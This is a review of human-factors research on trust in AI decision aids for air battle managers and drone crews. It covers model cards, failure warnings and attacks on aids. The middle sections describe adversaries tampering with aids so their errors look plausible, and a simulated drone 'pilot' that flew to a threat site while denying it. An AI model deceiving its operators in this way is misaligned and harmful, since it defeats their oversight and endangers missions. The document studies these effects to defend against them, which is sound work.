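Knowing about the cloud is useful only if the manager can see that a target is under it and has a better way to choose a weapon. Air traffic controllers face a similar problem. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, gave controllers a tool for detecting conflicts between aircraft. It was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. Controllers who know this can focus their own checking on the traffic that needs it. Fighter pilots have to make the same kind of choice when an autopilot flies for them.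 *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) points out that they must divide their attention between monitoring the autopilot and their other tasks.

### Reading about the AI or practising with it

A crew could learn an aid's strengths and weaknesses by reading a document or by using the aid. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. Model cards are short documents in which developers describe a machine learning model and its limits.

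The 60 participants were university students and staff who had all played video games regularly. Each controlled one aircraft in a simple computer game while a rule-based program, the agent, flew another. In four rounds of four minutes each, participants had to find out which targets were hostile and what weapons the hostile ones had. They could identify hostile targets from a safe distance, but had to fly within range of the targets' weapons to find out what those weapons were. The agent's aircraft withstood damage better than the participant's. Participants could let the agent choose its own tasks, set its priorities or steer it directly.

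Twenty participants read a six-page model card about the agent's algorithms, strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 flew a practice round with the agent. The remaining 20 learned the commands but got no details about how the agent behaved.

Both prepared groups gave the dangerous job to the sturdier aircraft more often than the unprepared group. The difference was largest in the first two rounds, after which the unprepared group began to do the same. Preparation therefore saved people about eight minutes of working this out themselves, which matters little in a game, but an interception could be over in that time.

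People who had read the card also steered the agent directly the most and let it choose its own tasks the least. People who had practised with it were the most willing to let it choose. Six participants from the other two groups said they avoided this automatic mode because they did not understand it and did not want to risk experimenting once the real rounds had begun.

| | Read the model card | Practised with the agent | No preparation |
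|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Correct answers in a three-question quiz on the agent | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

The average scores were almost identical. The card readers' scores varied less, but this difference was not statistically significant either. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 100 points.

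Bowers and colleagues think the card made people too cautious. Many who read it left all the weapons to the agent, which protected their own aircraft but made it impossible to finish early and earn a large time bonus. However, this strategy typically scored about 1,300 points, slightly more than any group's average. Many people who took more risk lost more points through damage than they gained by finishing early, so a commander might well prefer a cautious crew.

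The quiz results are less encouraging. The prepared groups scored only a little higher than the unprepared group, and the difference was not significant. The unprepared group averaged 1.5, which is what guessing would produce if each question had two possible answers, as appears to be the case. One question asked whether the agent would favour a quarter of the map with six more targets than any other. The correct answer was no, because the agent's rule required a lead of at least seven, but only 45% of the people who had read about its decision rules got this right.

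In interviews, 23 participants said it was useful to know how the agent chose its targets and route, because they could then predict what it would do. Thirteen mentioned its strengths and weaknesses, which helped them divide the work. Most thought the formulas behind the agent's automatic mode were too complicated to use during play. Eight of the card readers needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. A card for air battle managers should probably leave out the equation that scores each weapon and include a short instruction, such as to check for cloud before accepting an infrared weapon.

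The experiment does not show which kind of preparation leads to better-calibrated trust. Bowers and colleagues gave participants a trust questionnaire after the last round but do not report how the groups' answers compared, though others could make the comparison using their published data. The agent also never malfunctioned, so the experiment tested whether people could divide work sensibly with a machine that followed its rules, which is easier than noticing that a recommendation is wrong.

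Practice can also miss uncommon failures. In the cloud example, the aid gives a bad recommendation in cloud on 9 problems out of 100. A manager who practises on ten problems picked at random has a 39% chance of never seeing this failure and may conclude that the aid works in any weather. Instructors can prevent this by choosing cloudy problems, but only if they already know about the weakness. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured training and free experimentation. The structured part should probably include the failures listed in the document, because trainees may not encounter them by chance.

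In The War Zone's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a US Navy tactics instructor argues that pilots will need simulation because uncrewed aircraft may be hundreds of miles from them. He says building trust also requires some live flying, because people under pressure fall back on their basic training. The card readers who needed two rounds to make use of six pages mildly support his view.

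### Warning people that the AI will fail

Telling a crew that the machine makes mistakes takes much less effort. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested such a warning on 60 people, whose average age was 22.5. They worked in pairs as the navigator and photographer of a simulated drone. They believed the drone's pilot was a computer program with limited language skills, but it was a person in another room following a script.

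Johnson and colleagues compared three kinds of training, giving each to ten teams. Control training covered the basic task. In calibration training, participants also learned that the AI pilot was still in development and prone to malfunctions, and that they would need to be persistent with it. During practice it answered a message late, and a researcher suggested sending the message again. In coordination training, the AI pilot sent or requested information after 20 seconds instead of 60, as an example for participants to follow.

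Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, but each of the others had two. In some failures, the drone's equipment broke down, for example when the photographer's flight data disappeared. In others, the supposed program misinterpreted messages, applied the wrong speed and altitude or, in a simulated hijacking, flew the drone towards an enemy location.

Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" after the first and last missions. After the last mission, teams with calibration training reported more trust than the teams with coordination training or the control teams. But they overcame no more of the pilot's failures than the control teams and photographed targets no more efficiently. Teams with coordination training did better than the control teams on both measures.

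The warning may have made trust more stable without improving its calibration. Johnson and colleagues argue that it lowered people's expectations, so later failures surprised them less. If so, trust should already have been lower after the first mission, but they report a significant difference between the groups only after the last. Someone whose rating stays the same while a teammate repeatedly fails may have expected those failures or learned to excuse them. The training had no significant effect on scores from a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence.

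Perhaps the warning did not help performance because it told participants that the pilot would malfunction, but not in which situations or how to recognise the signs. This is like telling an air battle manager that an aid is 87% reliable without mentioning how cloud affects it. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people can use knowledge of how an algorithm works under particular conditions.

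They also point out that trust had little chance to affect the result in this task. Only the pilot could steer the drone, so participants who stopped trusting it could not take over. Air battle managers can usually reject a recommendation and make their own plan. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that calibration training would not help air battle managers. It is better evidence that people can keep trusting a machine without getting better at dealing with its failures.

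### One faulty drone among four

Crews will often work with several machines, so they also have to decide what one machine's failure implies about the rest. In the pull-down effect, one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in all of them. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control has failed. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated functions.

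Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, summarise early experiments on how one unreliable aid affects trust in others. In the first, university participants flew a simulated drone while automated aids monitored two gauges, and an unreliable aid reduced their trust in the reliable one. Later experiments found the same effect with four and eight gauges, only one of which had an unreliable aid. False alarms reduced trust more than missed warnings did.

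Rice and colleagues then asked 94 people online to imagine an airline flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and even the video screen in the seat. A second survey of 120 people, about a faulty fuel warning light in a rental car, had similar results. People who said they reacted more negatively to failing devices lost more trust in the devices that had not failed.

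That loss of trust is sometimes justified. Someone who learns that an airliner's oxygen masks are faulty might reasonably wonder about the maintenance of everything else. The inference is stronger when several machines run the same software. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that four drones share a software fault that makes each of them fail at 30% of its tasks, and that without the fault each fails at 2%. Before the mission, an operator should expect any drone to fail at about 5% of its tasks. If the first drone fails at its first task, the operator should now expect the other three to fail at nearly 20% of theirs. But if a damaged part in the first drone caused the failure, the operator should trust the others as before.

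Lyons and colleagues tested experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator to see whether the effect occurs outside such experiments (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). Thirteen current and former pilots each flew six scenarios with four drones. One drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios, and all four drones worked perfectly in the other two.

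Mator and Piper describe the study's method in their slides, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. The unreliable drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilots chose one drone to attack an important ground target.

The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when another drone was unreliable. They appear to have judged each drone on its own behaviour. The unreliable drone required more mental effort, and pilots reported less workload with drones they trusted more. According to Dolan, Lyons was surprised that it made no difference whether the four drones were all of one type or a mixture of two. If the pilots had been reasoning about shared faults, an error by one drone should have lowered their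 trust in others of its type more than in drones of the other type. But a brief lag that corrects itself is little reason to suspect the whole type, and Lyons suggested that pilots may not have had much cause to care about the difference in this scenario.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to crews in general. First, only 13 pilots took part, although the team had planned for 16. With a sample that small, a simple comparison of each pilot's own ratings reaches significance only if the average drop is at least 0.6 of a standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed a moderate pull-down effect. Second, the pilots always knew which drone had failed, because they either saw it themselves or heard about it within 20 seconds. The result therefore shows that experts can keep their trust specific when they know where the fault lies, but it doesn't show whether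 they can find the fault themselves.

An air battle manager may have much more trouble finding the source of an error when a plan comes from a chain of tools, like the one the Air Force tested in May 2026. After a poor plan, the manager would then naturally trust the whole chain less. A screen that showed each tool's contribution separately would at least make it possible to decide how much to trust each one.

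People who notice a failure may still disagree about its cause. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), participants worked with two robots whose communications broke off during the task. Some participants blamed a signal problem, some thought the robots were busy with more important work, and others thought the robots were rude or selfish. Each explanation leads to a different expectation about the next task, so training should cover the likely causes of a failure as well as its signs.

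### New software and new failures

All this teaching assumes the operator will later work with the same machine. In the Air Force's experiments, developers changed their tools within two weeks, often in response to the crews' comments. A manager who learned in the first week that a tool ignored cloud would keep making unnecessary checks after the developers fixed it, and would not know about any new fault the fix introduced. Each new version would need its own card, with the changes in behaviour at the top, and any major change would require more practice.

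Software that keeps learning during use is harder to document because its behaviour can change without a new version. CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a report from a security research centre at Georgetown University, lists the ability to learn and adapt among the new concerns about appropriate trust. However, Bowers and colleagues found that people without AI experience often wrongly assumed that every machine learning program learns as they use it. A manager who believes this might correct a tool once and expect it not to repeat the error.

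Experience with other AI systems does not reliably help. Among the prepared participants in the surveillance game, those who had worked with AI averaged 1.45 correct answers on the quiz, against 2.11 for those who had not. Bowers and colleagues suspect that they relied on preconceptions that did not apply to this agent. The subgroups were small and the trend was weak, but an officer who has used one company's tool for a year could easily bring the wrong expectations to another's.

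It is also unclear how long the benefits last. The participants in the surveillance game played four short rounds, and Johnson and colleagues' teams finished in one session of about seven hours. Air battle managers might read a card during a course and first need it months later, in a crowded air battle. They also know far more about aircraft and weapons than students do, so a short warning about cloud could be enough for them to work out the consequences for each weapon, but neither experiment tested this.

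A model card can include only known failures. A card could have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, because operational tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but it could not have warned them about a fault that had never appeared in a test or one that an enemy had deliberately caused.

Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that teamwork training has a similar limit. Coordination training helped teams to deal with the pilot's failures but not with the equipment failures, which called for unfamiliar solutions, such as sending a message through a different teammate. Johnson and colleagues think this is because teams rehearsed one routine exchange of information and never practised departing from it. They cite earlier research on an alternative called perturbation training, in which trainers disrupt a team's usual way of working. This training helped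 all-human teams to cope with new conditions. Instructors could adapt it to decision aids by removing the weather data in one exercise and entering a false missile range in the next, without telling the crew which fault to expect.

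## Crews whose systems have been tampered with

An attack is harder for a crew to deal with than an ordinary fault because the attacker can choose which errors the aid makes, and when. An enemy who entered a false missile range would want the crew to act on it, whereas an instructor who enters one wants the trainees to find it.

The invented aid gets 87 of 100 recommendations right and makes nine of its 13 errors in cloud, so a manager who knows this will check it there. If an attacker makes eight of the correct recommendations in clear weather wrong, the aid's accuracy drops to 79%, but the manager's checks still find only the nine errors in cloud.

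A good record is also less reassuring about tampering than about ordinary faults. If a fault spoiled one recommendation in 100 at random, an aid would have less than a 1% chance of making 500 recommendations without an error, so a crew that has seen such a run can almost rule out that fault. The same run doesn't help them rule out an enemy who is waiting for an important moment to interfere.

Errors caused by tampering may also look sensible. A fault might place a fighter on the wrong continent, which anyone would notice, but an attacker would prefer a plan that a competent officer could have written. Operators who watch for disagreements with the aid won't catch errors that match what they expect. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack, so they would hardly have questioned an aid that labelled the airliner an F-14.

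### Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust

Attackers can also gain by making a crew doubt an aid that works. In the master's thesis *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, US Marine Corps captain Thompson (2021) considers how a military force could weaken an adversary's human-AI teams. Thompson argues that users who lose trust in an AI system will either stop using it or check its output so closely that it no longer saves time.

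| | Crew trusts the aid | Crew distrusts the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is intact | The crew gets good advice quickly | The crew loses time or good advice |
| Aid is compromised | The crew follows bad advice | The crew falls back on its own judgement |

An enemy would want the crew in the top right or bottom left cell. A crew that distrusted its software enough to rebuild every plan would lose the time the software saves, even if nobody had altered any recommendations.

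Thompson divides the influences on trust into rational, affective and normative factors, or roughly evidence about the system, feelings about it and other people's expectations. Only the rational factors depend on how trustworthy the system is, so the other two can change trust while the system stays the same. The argument is theoretical, but the Patriot case fits it, because the Army's training raised crews' trust without making the computer more accurate.

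### What suspicion is

*The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) reviewed work on suspicion from fields as different as marketing and neurology. At the time, researchers had written a great deal about trust and distrust in automation but little about suspicion. The paper defines suspicion as a temporary state in which uncertainty, extra mental effort and a perception that someone may intend harm occur together. Part of the mental effort is thinking of alternative explanations for something that doesn't fit.

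Suppose an aid recommends sending away the only fighters protecting a tanker. The air battle manager isn't sure whether this is a mistake and starts to think of reasons for it. The fuel data may be out of date, or the software may have data on other fighters nearby. The manager is puzzled at this point, and becomes suspicious when considering that someone may have altered the data to leave the tanker exposed. A manager who was certain that the aid was wrong would distrust it but not be suspicious, because suspicion involves uncertainty.

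According to Bobko and colleagues, trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it. An aid that has worked well for six months should therefore arouse less suspicion than a mediocre one when it produces the same odd plan. That is a sensible response to ordinary faults, but it helps an attacker who targets the tool the crew trusts most.

Suspicion should also add to workload, since extra thinking is part of its definition. An operator who is already busy may have no capacity for it, and one who becomes suspicious has less attention for the rest of the battle. The expected effect on decisions is mixed, because looking for more information takes time but can reveal that something is wrong. Bobko and colleagues offered these ideas as propositions for other researchers to test.

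*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) describes several such tests from a research programme for the Air Force Research Laboratory. In one, 370 people reported their suspicion at different points in a task. It rose, levelled off and then declined. The experimenter had predicted this pattern, reasoning that suspicion is too demanding to keep up for long. These results were preliminary, but they suggest that the effect of a warning at the start of a long shift may wear off before an attack happens.

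In another experiment, participants watched videos in which students, some of whom had cheated, explained their scores. They then discussed the videos in groups. Participants were more suspicious after the discussion, especially if their group included an actor who voiced suspicion, and the effects were large. They were judging people, not software, but if crews react the same way to a questionable aid, one worried weapons director could make a whole AWACS crew suspicious. That would help during a real attack but slow the crew down otherwise.

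### False information in a command team

A crew can be misled even without an AI aid, if someone inserts false statements among the facts its members share. In *Effects of Cyber Disruption in a Distributed Team Decision Making Task*, Finomore, Sitz and colleagues (2013) gave eight three-person teams a complex logic problem that required them to combine pieces of information to work out a possible terrorist attack. The experimenters added nothing in one condition, and in the other two they added statements that either explicitly denied true facts or were merely suggestive.

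Explicit denials harmed the teams' performance, but suggestive statements did not. In an air battle, an explicit denial might be a message that the tanker is not at its planned position, and a suggestive statement might be that tankers sometimes move early. The crew can ignore the suggestive statement, but the denial contradicts the original report, so the crew has to spend time deciding which to believe and may choose the wrong one.

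The finding about suggestive statements is weak because the experiment had only eight teams. If every team worked under every condition, a simple comparison would be statistically significant only when the average difference was more than 0.8 of a standard deviation, so the researchers could have missed moderate harm from the statements. Subtle false information might also cause harm gradually, over a task longer than a single puzzle.

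Finomore and colleagues measured only the harm from believing false statements. Every statement they added was meant to disrupt the team, so a team that rejected all contradictions would have done well. In a real battle, a message that contradicts an earlier one is often a correction. A crew that ignored a correction to a tanker's position would send fighters to the wrong place.

### When an attacker takes over the drone's pilot

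Researchers at Arizona State University and their colleagues studied a more direct attack, in which a machine teammate starts working for the enemy. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments with a simulated drone. In the third, 40 students formed 20 teams, each with a navigator and a photographer. The pilot was supposedly a computer program, but was actually a trained experimenter in another room using a limited vocabulary. Johnson and colleagues used a similar arrangement to test training.

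Each team flew ten 40-minute missions, in two sessions a week or two apart. From the second mission on, the teams had to overcome failures within a time limit. The researchers call these automation failures when information disappeared from a display, and autonomy failures when the pilot misunderstood its teammates or did not anticipate what they needed. The attack came near the end of the last mission, when the pilot flew the drone to a site known to be a threat while denying it was doing so.

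The teams overcame more automation failures as they gained experience, but fewer autonomy failures. They did worse against the attack than against either type of failure. Of the three experiments, only this one included an attack, and each team faced it once.

Suspicion theory offers one explanation. By the tenth mission, the teams had seen the pilot misunderstand them many times, so when it went to the wrong place, they could assume it had misunderstood them again. The pilot's claim also gave them a reason not to look further. An air battle manager who knows that a tool is new and unreliable could likewise blame poor software for a deliberate error.

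The design allows other explanations. The attack came near the end of the last mission, which had 20 targets, compared with 11 to 13 in each earlier mission. The students may have been too tired or busy to notice where the drone was going. The attack was also new to them, whereas they had practised on the other failures. To separate these causes, the researchers would have to introduce the attack at different points and compare it with an innocent navigation error that took the drone to the same place.

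Demir and colleagues credit flexible communication with helping teams overcome failures, but their detailed example compares just two teams. In the more successful team, all members communicated more during every failure, and they overcame the attack. In the other, members communicated more only during the automation failure, and the photographer may not have noticed the attack. The researchers call the successful team's communication more rigid, yet its messages were less repetitive by their own measure (48% against 54%). It is easier for a crew to apply the simpler observation that the successful team communicated more when something went wrong.

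Low trust may not be enough to make people notice an attack. *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) also had an experimenter play the automated pilot of a simulated drone. Trust in the pilot fell over time, and the teams that performed worst trusted it least. Such a team may think the pilot is incompetent without asking whether someone else is controlling it. The low trust could also result from the poor performance, in which case raising trust would not help.

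Believing that a teammate is a machine may change how people work with it. In the first of the three experiments, all the pilots were human participants, but half of the 20 teams believed theirs was a computer program. Those teams liked the pilot more and reported less workload, but they planned less and were less efficient at photographing targets. None of these teams faced an attack, so the result doesn't show whether they would have been slower to suspect one.

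Like the logic puzzle, the drone attack tested only one kind of mistake. Demir and colleagues describe no mission in which the pilot took an odd route for a good reason, such as avoiding a threat the students could not see, so a team that objected to every surprising decision would have appeared to perform very well.

### Warning systems are decision aids too

Air forces could give crews software that detects attacks, so they don't have to rely on suspicion alone. But this software can miss attacks and raise false alarms, and operators can rely on it too much or too little, as with any other aid. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* that many researchers had worked on the security of unmanned vehicles but few on how operators detect and respond to attacks.

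In their larger report, *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested 32 Air Force officers on eight scenarios with an unmanned ground vehicle. A program called the Sentinel was supposed to alert the officers to cyber-attacks. In some scenarios it missed an attack, and in others it raised a false alarm.

Of the officers' responses to false alarms, 95.3% were highly desirable. An alert on its own did not make them more suspicious. Gay's doctoral dissertation on this research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, suggests that alerts instead prompt operators to search more widely for information, which may or may not lead to suspicion. After a false alarm, the search would turn up nothing and the officer could carry on.

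The officers handled missed attacks much worse than false alarms. They became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond, but 17.2% of their responses were less desirable and another 21.9% counted as over-reliance, presumably because some officers took the Sentinel's silence as a sign that all was well. The percentages match 25 poor responses out of 64 for missed attacks and 3 out of 64 for false alarms, which would mean each officer faced two scenarios of each kind. On those figures, poor responses were about eight times as common for missed attacks as for false alarms.

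Gay and colleagues also found that the more suspicious the officers were, the worse and slower their joint response with the Sentinel was. This does not show that suspicion hurt performance, because a missed attack is a hard problem that both raises suspicion and slows people down. Suspicion and poor performance would therefore occur together even if suspicion helped. A fairer test would compare more and less suspicious officers in the same scenario.

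Gay's dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Taken literally, this means that more suspicious operators responded faster, which contradicts the 2019 paper. The dissertation may have scored time so that a higher number meant a quicker response, but its summary doesn't explain this.

How much an operator should believe an alert depends on how common attacks are. For example, suppose a warning system detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of shifts without an attack.

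| Shifts with an attack | Chance of an attack after an alert | Chance of an attack if there is no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 20 in 100 | 83% | 1.3% |

In peacetime, five out of six alerts would be false, so a manager could reasonably keep using the aid while someone checks it. The one-in-six chance of compromise is below the 37.5% at which, in the earlier example, following the aid stopped being the better choice. During a war, the same alert would be a good reason to stop using the aid. The last column holds only if the warning system is intact. If an attacker who compromised the aid could also always prevent the alert, the chance of an attack on a wartime shift with no alert would be about 21% instead of 1.3%.

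Once operators know of an attack, they have to decide how to respond. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, describes experiments in which serving drone pilots used software that detected attacks and suggested how to recover. One suggestion was to switch from GPS to inertial navigation, which is less accurate but was more trustworthy during an attack. The pilots found the detection useful, but one said he would still end the mission because parts of the attack might remain.

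His caution could be a mistake or good judgement. An attack on one system may well extend to others, while an ordinary fault often affects a single machine, so a general loss of trust is easier to justify after an attack than after a fault. But if crews end the mission every time they detect an attack, an enemy can stop missions with attacks that would otherwise do little damage.

A University of Virginia project, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), had drone pilots choose between recovery options that differed in quality and in how long they delayed the mission. The researchers expected pilots working with a Sentinel to choose better than either would alone. They also wanted the simulations to teach pilots to stay somewhat suspicious when no alert has sounded, which is when the ground-vehicle officers had the most trouble.

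### Security analysts and an AI that ranks alerts

In the security operations centres that defend computer networks, analysts already work through long streams of alerts with AI that recommends which ones to take seriously. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) simulated this work with people who were familiar with technical systems, though not all were professional analysts. The alerts included harmless cases, real attacks, borderline cases and misleading ones. The researchers recorded each decision and how long it took, and asked participants to explain their reasoning.

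Some participants accepted more and more of the AI's recommendations, decided faster and began to call their decisions "obvious". Others saw a misleading recommendation early on and stayed sceptical. They kept checking by hand and often overruled the AI, even after its recommendations had improved. Both groups tended to stay in their pattern, and a serious failure was more likely to change their minds than a gradual improvement.

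If air battle managers behave in the same way, one who saw an attack make the aid fail badly might go on rejecting its good advice for the rest of the shift, even after technicians had repaired it. A manager whose first hour with the aid went smoothly might miss the start of an attack in the second.

However, the study is weak evidence that early errors cause lasting scepticism. Malamas and Koutras write that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare people who saw early errors with people who saw early successes. Perhaps everyone saw the early error but only some noticed it. Those who noticed may have been more careful from the start, and would then have checked more regardless of what the AI did first. The paper also doesn't report the number of participants or any statistical tests.

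Participants were also more likely to accept a recommendation worded assertively than one with qualifications, even if they had been sceptical before. Frequent displays of high confidence increased acceptance too. These findings support Thompson's claim that trust can change while a system's accuracy stays the same. An air battle manager should therefore disregard confident wording on the screen unless the developers have shown that the aid is right more often when its wording is confident.

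### How much suspicion is worth its cost

A manager who becomes suspicious more easily will catch more attacks but also reject more good advice. In the earlier figures, an intact aid correctly identifies 15 more contacts out of 100 than the manager would alone, and a compromised one identifies 25 fewer. Suppose each shift has 100 contacts, attacks occur on 5 shifts out of 100, and a suspicious manager ignores the aid for the whole shift.

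If attacks occur on five of 100 shifts and the manager becomes suspicious on four of them, that saves 100 correct identifications. Each false suspicion loses 15, so seven false suspicions among the 95 normal shifts cancel the benefit. If attacks occur on 20 shifts and the manager again catches four out of five, the benefit is 400 identifications, and it takes 27 false suspicions among the 80 normal shifts to cancel it. A level of suspicion that loses more identifications than it saves in peacetime can therefore be worthwhile in a war, when attacks are more frequent.

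These totals weight all errors equally. An attacker would try to cause the most damaging ones, such as a shot at an airliner, so the totals understate the value of suspicion. Rather than ignore the aid, the manager could check only the ten most consequential recommendations of a shift and keep using the aid for the rest. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take five minutes. They have to use a source that the attacker is unlikely to have reached, such as a pilot who can see the contact.

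Researchers need to measure both missed attacks and false suspicion to find this balance for real crews. Gay and colleagues measured both, and false alarms did little harm to decisions in their experiment. That result favours a sensitive warning system, but the officers faced only eight scenarios, and a crew might grow tired of false alarms after months of them. The operator of a single vehicle may also find it easier to check an alert than a manager whose aircraft are hundreds of kilometres away.

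Malamas and Koutras included both good and misleading recommendations, so they could calculate from their records how often each group was right to overrule the AI, but they report only how people's behaviour changed. Training based only on the logic puzzle and the drone hijacking could produce crews who are very good at spotting attacks but too slow to use a working aid.

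## Tracking operators' mental state during a cyber-attack

Operators may miss an attack because they are too busy, too tired or too ready to trust what they see. An instructor who knew the reason could address it, but operators can't report an attack they haven't noticed. Researchers have therefore tried to use bodily signals to infer operators' mental state (their workload, stress, fatigue, attention, trust or suspicion at a given moment).

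Arrabito and colleagues (2024) reviewed this idea for the Royal Canadian Navy. They worried that crews might trust AI that detects cyber-attacks more or less than its performance warrants, and they wanted to track mental state mainly for training. The officers supervising an unmanned ground vehicle illustrate the concern about trust, since they responded poorly when their warning program missed an attack.

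The research comes from ships' officers, airline pilots, students and other volunteers. None of it tested air battle managers during an attack.

### What the sensors record

Sensors measure trust and suspicion only indirectly, through physical signals. Each signal changes for several reasons, and some change much faster than others.

| Signal | What it responds to | Typical delay | What else affects it |
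|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical activity of the brain (EEG) | Alertness, drowsiness, mental effort | Milliseconds | Blinks, speech, a clenched jaw, head movement |
| Blood oxygenation in the brain (fNIRS) | Mental effort in the area under the sensor | Several seconds | Heartbeat, breathing, movement, blood flow in the scalp |
| Heart rate | Stress, effort | A few seconds | Posture, caffeine, illness, fitness |
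| Heart rate variability (differences in the time between beats) | Stress and effort over a period | Half a minute to several minutes | Breathing, speech, age |
| Skin conductance | Arousal, surprise | One to three seconds | Heat, hand movement |
| Pupil size | Mental effort, arousal | About a second | Brightness of the screen |
| Gaze | Where the person is looking | Almost none | Screen layout, habit, the task |

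Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up small voltages from large groups of brain cells. Analysts divide the signal into frequency bands, such as the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles a second), which is usually strongest when a person is relaxed with their eyes closed. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull into only the outer layer of the brain and measures how much comes back, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* that EEG is better at showing when brain activity happens and fNIRS is better at showing where.

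Both methods work best on people who sit still and stay silent, which air battle managers rarely do. Solovey, Girouard and colleagues examined whether head and face movements, typing and mouse use interfere with fNIRS, to help researchers plan realistic experiments. A weapons director who talks to pilots all day would move their jaw and face during nearly every minute of the recording.

Heart rate and skin conductance are easier to record but less specific. They mainly reflect arousal, the body's general readiness to act, which rises in response to threats, arguments and good news alike. Kohn and colleagues call heart rate variability and skin conductance exploratory as measures of trust and doubt that they will ever correlate more than moderately with it, although in theory an operator in a dangerous situation should feel less stress if they trust their partner. In the F-16 simulator, heart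 rate was useless for judging an individual pilot at a given moment.

Different signals can also seem to conflict. In *EEG and ECG changes during deep-sea manned submersible operation* (2017), pilots' heart rates and stress ratings rose during the task, while an EEG measure suggested that they became less alert in the later hours. Both results can be right, because a person can be stressed and drowsy at once. A single "mental state" score that averaged the two might look normal when the operator needed a break. The EEG measure also compares alpha activity with the eyes closed and open, and a manager can't close their eyes during an engagement.

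Workload and stress are hard to separate, even with brain sensors. *How Stress Affects Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy (fNIRS) Measurements of Mental Workload* reports that some participants had enjoyed a demanding task and done well, while others had worried and struggled. If worry alters the signal, two operators with the same workload could get different readings, and a supervisor might take work away from the wrong one.

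### From a raw signal to an estimate of trust

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used more kinds of sensor than earlier studies of trust. Its 12 participants checked a simulated AI system that classified satellite data as showing troop movements or not. Each worked with four versions of the system on separate days. Two versions were right 67% of the time and two 84%, though nobody told the participants this. They could review the data behind a classification before agreeing or disagreeing with it, while also choosing places on a map for the satellites to photograph.

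Participants wore sensors for EEG, fNIRS, heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements. Every 45 seconds the task stopped and they rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this autonomous system" on a sliding scale. This produced 2,304 ratings, each paired with the sensor data from the preceding 45 seconds.

The raw recordings needed a lot of cleaning. The researchers filtered slow drift, muscle noise and interference from the electricity supply out of the heart signal, then checked every detected heartbeat by eye. They used a statistical method to separate the EEG recording into components and removed by hand those that came from blinks and eye movements. A laboratory can do this after the experiment, but a crew under attack would need software to do it within seconds.

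The researchers then reduced each 45-second recording to numbers such as average pupil size or the strength of the alpha band at one electrode. They added records of button clicks and background information about each participant, for a total of 680 numbers.

Most bodily measures mean little without the same person's normal level for comparison. A heart rate of 85 is 25 beats a minute above normal for a manager whose usual rate is 60, but only 5 above for one whose usual rate is 80. To get resting values, Rindfuss and colleagues had participants stare at a cross on the screen for two minutes before each session and for 45 seconds before each later trial. They tried eight ways of adjusting the heart, skin, breathing and eye measures, including subtracting the resting value and dividing by it, because nobody knows which is best for every signal.

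Crews on duty have no such rest period every six minutes. The submersible pilots' results suggest that a baseline recorded at the start of the shift would be out of date after several hours. One recorded during the battle might already include the effects of the attack. The best available baseline may be the same person's data from many ordinary shifts, which means storing much more information about each operator.

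Finally, the researchers used a statistical procedure to select useful measures and combine them into a formula that predicted the trust ratings. They built the formula from five of each participant's six trials per day and tested it on the remaining one. On average, it explained 64% of the variation in the unseen ratings. Its typical error was 13% of the scale, compared with about 21% for always guessing the overall average.

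This is a promising result for people the researchers had already measured, but it doesn't show how much the bodily signals contributed. Some participants gave high ratings throughout and others gave low ones, so knowing who the person was would help a good deal in predicting their ratings. The model fitted to all the data kept 14 items of background information, including age and race, which is enough to work out the average trust of each of the 12 participants without any sensor. Other candidate measures included how often participants agreed with the system and their own rating, after each trial, of how much they had relied on it. It would be useful to compare the model with a simple prediction from the person's average rating in that day's other trials. If the simple prediction did nearly as well, the headset would add little.

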